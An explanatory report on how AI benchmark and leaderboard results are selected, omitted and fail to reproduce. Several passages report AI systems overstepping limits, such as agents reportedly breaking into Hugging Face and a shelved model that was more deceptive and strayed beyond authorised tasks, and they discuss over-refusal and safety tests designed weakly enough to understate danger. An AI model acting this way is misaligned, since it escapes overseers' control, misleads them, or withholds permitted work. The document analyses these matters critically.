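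### Did every provider have the same chance?

Singh and colleagues accused the Arena of an "unstated policy" that let a few preferred providers test many variants. They inferred from the absence of academic laboratories that only some providers knew about the option. The Arena responded that any provider could submit as many variants as its system could handle, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. It added that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

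Cohere's nine private tests show that a smaller company could get access, but other small providers may not have known they could ask. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had submitted no private variants before its experiments and learned about the practice in discussions with the Arena that began in November 2024.

In March 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the Arena, published rules on listing and testing models that restricted the leaderboard to models outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024). In its 2025 reply, the Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. This suggests that private testing was public knowledge, but that permission to test many variants at once was not clearly written down. Without a record of which providers asked to test privately and which ones the Arena turned away, outsiders can't tell whether it favoured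 anyone.

One dispute about access is mostly about definitions. The Arena said that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard and that the true figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had divided these models into two groups. Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models with downloadable weights that are not fully open source received 29.7%. The combined share of 38.6% is close to the Arena's figure.

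The two sides disagree more about how often each model should appear. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. The Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. More battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more prompts to learn from, but they don't raise the model's expected score.

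### What the Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the policy of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Policy of 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | The Arena shares results for unreleased models privately with the provider |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several, subject to the system's constraints |
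| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No equal-share rule |
| Give more battles to models whose scores are uncertain | Roughly equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | The Arena keeps a public list |

The Arena has adopted the recommendation on listing retired models, but not the two that would have stopped providers from choosing among undisclosed scores. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test or withhold the score, but a provider can still withdraw an unreleased model before the test ends.

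The Arena's main response to selection bias is a warning label, the "preliminary" tag, which it introduced on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag applies to models that providers tested anonymously before release, and it stays until the model has enough fresh votes. The Arena originally planned to apply the tag only when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The adopted rule covers any anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

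Readers can use the label to see when luck is likely to matter most, but how well it works depends on whether the earlier votes still count. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes, pooling them with 2,000 new ones will reduce the expected excess only to about 7 points. Calculating the score from new votes alone would remove this bias at once, though the score would be noisier at first. The Arena is able to do this. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The Arena gave no reason in its changelog, so the change may have had nothing to do with private testing.

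The 2026 policy also addresses the problem that Maverick exposed. If a provider wants a score before a model is available elsewhere, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

A newer, undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rules on private variants and preliminary scores. It tightens the conditions for listing a model and no longer mentions that providers may choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Changelog entries up to 26 October 2026 record no further change to private testing.

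Readers still can't see how many variants a provider tried. Willison asked for a footnote beside each top model listing the number of variants and all their scores, which would help readers distinguish a consistently strong model family from one with a single lucky or well-tuned member. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask providers for the number of candidates and a record of how they chose them before seeing any results. They warn that the number alone would not be enough, because readers couldn't tell from it whether the provider used feedback from one test to design the next variant.

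## What do AI companies leave out when they release a model?

When a company releases a model, it decides which benchmark scores to publish, and it usually runs many of the tests itself. It publishes the results in an announcement and a technical report. The announcement is for customers, and combines a table of scores with prices, testimonials and examples of the model's work. The technical report, often called a system card or model card, describes the test methods and safety results in more detail.

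Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists achievements from pre-release testing. The models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such a list shows what a model can do, but not how often it failed at similar work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes praise from early customers, who are also unlikely to say much about failures.

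System cards include more unfavourable information. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's two models. The card has chapters on biological threats, hacking, alignment and resistance to malicious instructions, as well as a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But many people will see only the benchmark table. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's developer account posted the table on X thirty seconds after announcing the model.

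### Why is a score missing?

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with leading foreign ones in eight areas, using only published scores. Many cells in its tables are marked "not reported". Agarwal and Jain write that the developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the score private, or may have left it out for strategic reasons. The test may also not apply to that kind of model. They don't choose among these explanations because the public record doesn't show which is right.

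Some missing scores clearly don't indicate weakness. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6% on the knowledge test MMLU and 98.6% on the mathematics test MATH-500. The four leading foreign models in the comparison had no published score on either. Many models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates the best ones, which is called saturation. Their developers have moved on to harder tests.

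Missing scores can also make a strong model look weak. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, with 79.2% against 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Agarwal and Jain found no Opus 5 scores on three other coding benchmarks, so GPT-5.6 Sol leads all three in their table. They attribute the missing scores to Anthropic's choice of what to publish. That choice seems to vary between releases, because Anthropic reported a score for Claude Fable 5 on one of the three, Terminal-Bench 2.1, in June 2026, according to a review by the software company CodingFleet.

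A reader can sometimes narrow down the explanations with other evidence.

| Possible reason for the gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The benchmark is saturated | Earlier models and rivals already score near the maximum |
| The benchmark is faulty | Auditors or maintainers have found many bad questions |
| The test costs too much | Developers report only part of it, or cite its price |
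| Nobody ran it | The company says so, or the model can't do that kind of task |
| The score was poor | Internal records or an insider show that the company had the score and withheld it |

The last row requires evidence that the company knew its model did badly, which a poor score in an independent test does not provide. Yann LeCun's remarks about Llama 4 come closer because he was a senior person at Meta, although they concerned the use of different models for different benchmarks.

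Faulty questions are common enough to be a plausible reason for dropping a benchmark. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) selected benchmarks that appeared in the benchmark tables of at least two of five releases from 2026. They added benchmarks from a leading conference, for a total of 168, and had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks. The agent found major defects, such as missing instructions or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of them. This estimate is rough, because on one benchmark only 58% of the agent's findings closely matched the maintainers' own list of repairs and 71% matched at least partly, though some of the others were also real defects.

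However, companies don't consistently drop the benchmarks with the most defects. Anthropic's latest table includes Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and leaves out GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The agent flagged 137 of the 500 questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam and 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

### The table for Claude Fable 5.2

The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers 14 benchmarks and five models: Fable 5.2, its predecessor Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison was up to date when Anthropic made it, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November.

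Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 on all 14 benchmarks in Anthropic's table. Most of the gains are far too large to be luck. On a test of remote freelance work, for instance, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. But the table can't show whether the model got worse at anything Anthropic left out.

Anthropic did publish two results in which Fable 5.2 came second. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. On a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 scored highest against a written marking scheme, but Opus 5.5 had a higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785.

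Ten of the table's 70 cells are blank, and all ten are for competitors' models, seven for Gemini 4 Carbon and three for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may have had no published score to copy, or may not have wanted to pay to test a rival's model. On the hacking and protein-design tests, a rival's safeguards might also have blocked the requests. Anthropic could in principle have left out rivals' high scores, but it included Gemini's winning score on AutomationBench and its score on a chart-reading test, where Gemini was less than a point behind.

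Several of the printed scores are also less comparable than they look:

- On one hacking benchmark, a footnote explains that each company's score comes from different tasks.
- On a coding benchmark, Gemini ran at "medium effort" and Fable 5.2 at "xhigh", a setting that gives a model more time to think. By default the table uses each model's highest available effort.
- The computer-use score covers only part of the benchmark.
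- The hacking and protein-design scores belong to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, which only approved organisations can use.

Anthropic discloses all of this in the table or below it, so a careful reader can allow for it. The use of Mythos matters most to ordinary customers because Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Customers would probably get worse results on tests in those fields than the table suggests. On a benchmark of scientific research, Anthropic gives both versions' scores, which are nearly identical (74.6% and 75.3%).

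Independent testers had the same problem with the first Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but still scored a record 53%. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions it had refused. It ranked much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The effect depended on the test, though. Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, found that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only slightly.

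### Which benchmarks disappeared?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it described the model as the best on "nearly all tested benchmarks". By November, Anthropic's table no longer included most of the benchmarks that CodingFleet's review highlights.

| Benchmark in June | Fable 5's result | In the table for Fable 5.2? |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 23.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 | Yes, as version 2.0 |
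| SWE-bench Pro | 21.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5%, against 93.0% for GPT-5.5 | No |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 38.6%, against 14.5% for Opus 4.8 | No |

Saturation is a good explanation for dropping GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5 led by three questions out of 198. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test on which Fable 5 scored only 38.6%. Anthropic may have found a better test of the same skill, or Fable 5.2 may have improved less on Blueprint-Bench 2 than on other tests. Readers can't tell which without a score for Fable 5.2.

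The general pattern does not suggest Anthropic was hiding losses. It dropped SWE-bench Pro even though Fable 5 had led GPT-5.5 on it by more than 20 points. It also tested Fable 5.1 on every benchmark in the new table, so readers can compare the two versions despite the change in tests.

OpenAI emphasised different tests for GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, and 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Vellum, a software company that reproduced some of OpenAI's tables, also lists AutomationBench, BrowseComp (a test of finding information online) and a test of computer-aided design. Of these five benchmarks, only AutomationBench appears in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2.

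It is unclear, for example, why Anthropic gave no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.2. Agarwal and Jain list 30.2% for the older Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.2 could be far behind OpenAI's model, which scored 99.9%. But that score leaves almost no room for another model to do better, so Anthropic would have little reason to feature the benchmark even if Fable 5.2 had done just as well.

When OpenAI and Anthropic publish results for the same test, their figures mostly agree. Both give GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Fable 5.1 31.4% on AutomationBench. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's figure for GPT-6 Astra (68.1%) is higher than the 64.6% that The Next Web quotes from OpenAI. Both figures are probably from the same benchmark, because OpenAI's previous model has 22.4% in both sources. If so, Anthropic did not understate OpenAI's score. OpenAI disclosed that it had used modified settings for Claude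 on the design test.

Google publishes its technical reports separately, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Anthropic compared its model with a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, so a reader can't fill the seven blank cells just by looking up a score for "Gemini 4".

Outside testers sometimes measure things that the announcements leave out. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 72.6% of the factual questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. It also attempted more questions, and the two effects cancelled out, so its score on the company's index was level with Fable 5's. None of the 14 benchmarks in the table for Fable 5.2 separately measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining.

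Dropping tests can also hide chance declines. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market in which each developer's published score is the highest it has obtained so far:

new published score = max(old published score, latest measurement)

In this model, a company that gets a lower score keeps showing the old one. The published score will gradually rise even if the company's true ability never changes, just as it does for a developer who picks the best of several equal variants. Dave and colleagues assume this behaviour to represent how companies report scores, but they don't measure how often real companies do it.

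### When a low score is good news

In safety testing, a low score may be the favourable result. If a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the company can argue that it is safe to release. A company that wants a low score therefore has less reason to test thoroughly, because a weak test tends to make a dangerous model look harmless.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A company that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as completed when any of them succeeds, the rate will be about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are accurate, but the second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Giving the model better instructions, more time or useful tools can also raise the success rate.

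Small tests add to the problem. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a company considered a model dangerous when it scored at least 50% on a test of that size, a model that would answer 60% of such questions correctly in the long run would still score below 50% about one time in eight. Publishing the lowest of several scores would bias the result downwards by as much as publishing the highest inflates a capability score.

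OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how an easier test can hide an increase in a dangerous ability. The company used a virology test in which models pick one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with a later test by SecureBio, which created the benchmark. In SecureBio's recommended format, which requires models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its limit. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of choosing the easier format to hide the gain.

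A low score on a test for misbehaviour is more convincing if another model has scored high on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted task when it is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The older model's score shows that the test can detect the behaviour, but Astra could still misbehave in situations that the test doesn't cover.

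Companies sometimes want high scores on dangerous abilities. Anthropic includes two hacking benchmarks in its table for Fable 5.2, and high scores on them help sell the model to security teams. On the same page, Anthropic warns that criminals could use these abilities in major cyberattacks. Companies are therefore probably less likely to understate a model's hacking skill than its knowledge of biological weapons, which few customers would pay for.

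Ordinary safety tests have gaps too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tabulated the benchmarks in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. The only bias test for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to expose stereotypes. BBQ was one of two bias tests for Claude Opus 4.6. When they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, BBQ accuracy ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

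The same experiment shows why a company should report some safety scores in pairs. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless ones (the correlation was −0.42). A release that reports only the first score can make excessive caution look like a pure improvement.

Faulty safety benchmarks make these gaps harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' agent found major defects in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share among the nine areas they audited. Many of these defects involved grading, and a grader that misses a harmful answer makes a model look safer than it is.

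### What do the technical reports leave out?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Its 28 requirements cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model tested, the uncertainty in the scores and how human experts performed. The paper lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with existing reports. It also criticises claims that a model scored above the human average when the company doesn't explain which humans it means.

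Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the checklist's requirements are alternatives to each other, which left 23 on which to compare the reports. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled disagreements in a group. The team also sent its assessments to the companies for comment.

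For 16 of the 23 requirements, at least one report complied fully or in part for at least one test. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, described in full how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is especially relevant to selective reporting because a company that doesn't commit to a threshold in advance can decide that a score is acceptable after seeing it.

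| Report | Most requirements met, fully or in part, for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some requirements don't apply to every test. Results also vary within a report, which the table doesn't show. The o3 report met only 8 of 22 requirements for another of its biology tests.

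Each company left out things that another included. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google gave the margin of error without the human experts' scores, and the other two did the opposite. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

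These findings probably overstate how much the industry discloses. Reed and colleagues chose reports for their unusual detail, and some companies had published no report for their leading models. On the other hand, the checklist didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports, and McCaslin helped design it, so it partly reflects the team's view of what matters. An unmet requirement also doesn't mean the missing information was unfavourable.

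*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index had changed its questions and added several companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

Some companies prepare a report for the index, and its researchers gather information on the rest themselves. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not prepare reports but responded to their initial scores. Companies without reports met on average 57% of the requirements about the model, but only 25% of those about the data, computing power and labour behind it. They may have lacked the chance to supply unpublished facts. To check this, the researchers looked at six items that a company can satisfy only by making something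 public. Companies that prepared reports met 4.6 of these on average and the others met 3.5, which suggests that the companies without reports were somewhat less open to begin with.

### Who can publish a bad result?

Some of the most important unfavourable results concern models that are never released. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

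Cancelling the release was a sensible response to those results, and OpenAI acknowledged the reason. But companies usually publish a system card when they launch a model, so they have no routine place to report the scores of a model they shelve. This can bias the public record even if every published card is honest. If a company tests several candidates for deception and releases the one that passes, some of that model's good result may be luck. The safety results of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would be easier to interpret alongside those of the model that failed.

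Outside evaluators can publish results that a company would rather leave out, but only if their contracts allow it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

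METR's access soon led to a public assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to the assessment, which is dated 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Anthropic also included METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 in its system card.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, which could keep a bad result out of the news until after a launch. Each evaluator also works within an agreed scope, so its right to publish doesn't help reveal problems it had no permission to examine.

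Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some findings confidential. A detailed account of how a model answered questions about weapons could help someone build a weapon. Publishing a private test could let its questions leak into the training data of future models, which would make their scores on that test meaningless. Evaluators who work inside a company may also see trade secrets and unreleased products.

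Most of these reasons justify withholding details rather than the result itself. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can publish one sample question with the dangerous parts removed. They also counted a requirement as met when a company omitted details for security reasons but an outside party had confirmed the information. A company could likewise publish an unfavourable safety score and let an outside evaluator confirm the method.

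## What happens to published gains when others rerun the experiments?

An independent rerun is an evaluation repeated by people who did not develop the method. In the simplest kind, they run the original code again to see whether they get the same number. In a more demanding kind, they also make the comparison fairer by giving the new method and the baseline the same data, software and hardware, tuning both with equal effort, repeating the runs with several random seeds, and reporting every benchmark. Published gains often shrink in this second kind of rerun, and some disappear, but others remain.

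Tuning means searching for good settings. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far a network's weights move at each step of training. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and copies the baseline's settings from an old paper, part of the published gain comes from the extra search.

A rerun can fail by a little or a lot. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, grades each attempt from 0 to 10. An exact repeat that averages out the randomness or holds it fixed gets 10. A sound repeat that uses the original code but lands just outside the agreed range can still get 7. Many published reruns report only whether a result "reproduced", which hides how close the failed ones came.

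### Early reruns

Around 2020, reruns in three subfields gave researchers reason to doubt years of reported progress. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods, published at leading conferences, for recommending items such as films or products. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods often beat six of those, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

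In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Some papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of older methods. When the team tuned every method properly under the same conditions, most performed about equally well.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) focused on how chance affects reported scores. Training a program to play Atari games is slow, so papers typically reported only a few runs. The team ran several published algorithms 100 times each and found that scores from so few runs varied too much to support some of the published conclusions.

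### Ten seeds for reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models that other teams had trained to solve mathematics problems. Most of these teams had further trained an existing model with reinforcement learning. The teams had used different testing software, settings and numbers of runs, so their published scores were hard to compare.

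In the rerun, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model with the same software on the same type of rented computer, using the best settings for each. The main tests were short. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. They therefore ran AIME and a similar 40-question test ten times per model, and the longer tests three times.

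The reported gains for OpenRS, a family of three small models, were 10–15% on several of these tests. DeepScaleR started from the same model and was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| OpenRS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| OpenRS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 73.0% | 53.7% |
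| OpenRS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 69.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 76.2% | 55.5% |

None of the OpenRS gains was statistically significant. DeepScaleR's gains held up, and on AIME they were about eight points in both years.

A single run of each model could easily have missed this gain. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points for the starting model and 6.6 for DeepScaleR. With one run each, the measured gap would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, as large as the gap. Ten runs each reduce that to 2.6 points. Repeated runs can't make up for the small number of questions, so the similar gain on the 2025 questions is valuable extra evidence.

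Some other gains held up in the rerun. OpenThinker, which learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for an ordinary model of the same family and size. On AIME 2025, the scores were 26.0% and 7.3%. Reinforcement learning also helped more when teams started from a model with less prior training.

### Faster training, against a well-tuned baseline

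An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Researchers proposing alternatives have typically claimed that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A twofold speedup would mean reaching the same quality with half the training text.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten challengers. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on different amounts of text. For the smaller models they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly helped, until nothing improved the result further. To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

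L = αD⁻ᴮ + β

Here L is the model's prediction error on new text, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants the team estimated. If a competing optimizer reaches a given error with 10 billion words and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup is 1.3.

No challenger was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten language benchmarks and Muon, one of the best challengers, averaged 67.0%.

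Much of the difference between the published claims and the rerun results came from the baseline. Several papers had used training settings from GPT-3, a 2020 model. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate in those settings. The developers of the challenger Soap had tuned their baseline separately, and their published speedup of 1.4 was the closest to the rerun result.

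The Sophia paper reported a twofold speedup over AdamW, but when the training text was properly shuffled, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under half a billion parameters. The developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the text, and AdamW's best learning rate is much lower on unshuffled text. They had no bad result to hide, and readers could not have discovered the problem from a results table.

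### When the rerun is disputed

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that the advantage need not fade. In their tests on models from 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer were each about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size.

The dispute is about how to choose settings for models that are too expensive to tune fully. Qiu and colleagues tuned the smallest model, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as the network got wider. When they left both settings unchanged, the alternative optimizers quickly lost their advantage over AdamW. When they adjusted Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1.

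Wen and colleagues had also predicted the best settings for their largest model from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all four optimizers at larger sizes by doubling and halving the settings, and neither change ever improved the results. This makes their explanation plausible, but the teams also used different training data and batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues accept that the two studies are hard to reconcile fully.

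According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2% change in prediction error can be equivalent to a 40% change in computing power. By that measure, speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by little more than 1% in error. Slight mistuning can therefore hide a real gain if it affects the rerun, or create a false one if it affects the baseline. Even so, both teams found less than the speedup of 2 that many papers had claimed.

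### Nine improvements to the same method

Retraining all of a large model's weights for a new task is expensive, so many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Other researchers have since published many variants with large reported gains. The paper introducing one variant, PiSSA, reported about 10% higher accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

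*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned their comparisons and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. It then compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA at many learning rates. The results below are for a small Google model trained on mathematics problems, with each score averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
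|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | +4.6 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | +3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | −4.3 |
| Best for each | 20.5% | 20.7% | +0.2 |

PiSSA and LoRA score about the same when each uses its best learning rate. But if both are tested only at 0.00002, PiSSA looks about 50% better than LoRA, and if both are tested only at 0.0011, it looks clearly worse. PiSSA works best with smaller steps because it starts training at a point where the error changes more sharply as the weights move.

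The pattern was similar on another small model, where all nine variants and LoRA finished within 0.84 points of each other. On larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the team tested only four variants, and the gaps stayed under two points. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that gains over plain LoRA often disappear when researchers search widely for good settings. At a very low learning rate, one variant led by 11 points.

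Some variants may be useful despite these results. Lee and colleagues mention one that they didn't test, whose developers searched many learning rates and still reported a gain of about 2%. A variant that works at a wider range of settings could also save its users time.

### A cheap baseline for an expensive method

Some of the newest evidence is more favourable to the original claims. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) studied methods that use large language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. One of the low-compute alternatives predicts each paper's subject from its words, then adjusts the prediction using the known subjects of linked papers.

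Podstawski tuned this baseline for 50 rounds on 24 tasks from three recent studies and compared it with the best published score for a language-model method. The baseline trailed by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 tasks it came within three points of the published score or beat it. But the published score was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a significance test, and it led by more than ten points on Reddit posts.

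The comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the published score was the highest among several methods and so was probably partly due to luck. Podstawski also didn't rerun the methods that need more compute, so the results can show how much a low-compute method achieves but can't confirm the published scores.

### Eighteen studies of commercial models

Results from commercial language models are especially hard to reproduce because the company that owns a model can change or withdraw it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) started with 85 articles from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. They found 18 that used OpenAI models and appeared to provide complete code and data, and tried to repeat those studies. Thirteen were unusable because they lacked files, had broken code, or depended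 on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

The team repeated the other five up to 30 times each, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether each original score fell within the middle 95% of the new scores.

| What the original study tested | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | Far below the published scores |
| Summarising code | No published score matched |
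| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 scores matched |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds matched |
| Organising computer logs | 25 of 32 scores matched |

Angermeir and colleagues count the last two as partly reproducible and the others as not reproducible. In the translation study, GPT-4 originally translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but in 15 new runs the rate never rose above 56%.

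The cause of this large drop is unclear. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so the team had to choose one. They also had to set up the software for five programming languages themselves, and they deliberately did not ask the original authors for help. Any of these choices could have lowered the score, but an error in the original study could also explain the drop.

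Some reruns produced higher scores than the original papers. In the study of computer logs, several original scores were slightly lower than anything in the reruns. In the study of code summaries, the newer model did better on Java than originally reported, and worse on PHP. A failure to reproduce a score therefore does not always mean that someone inflated it.

The conferences had given many of these articles a badge for reusable code and data, but half of those articles did not meet the badge's requirements a year later.

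### Who carries out reruns?

Reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out that conferences give them too little time, and that many leading results require computers most researchers don't have access to. It proposes that the research community check code after publication instead.

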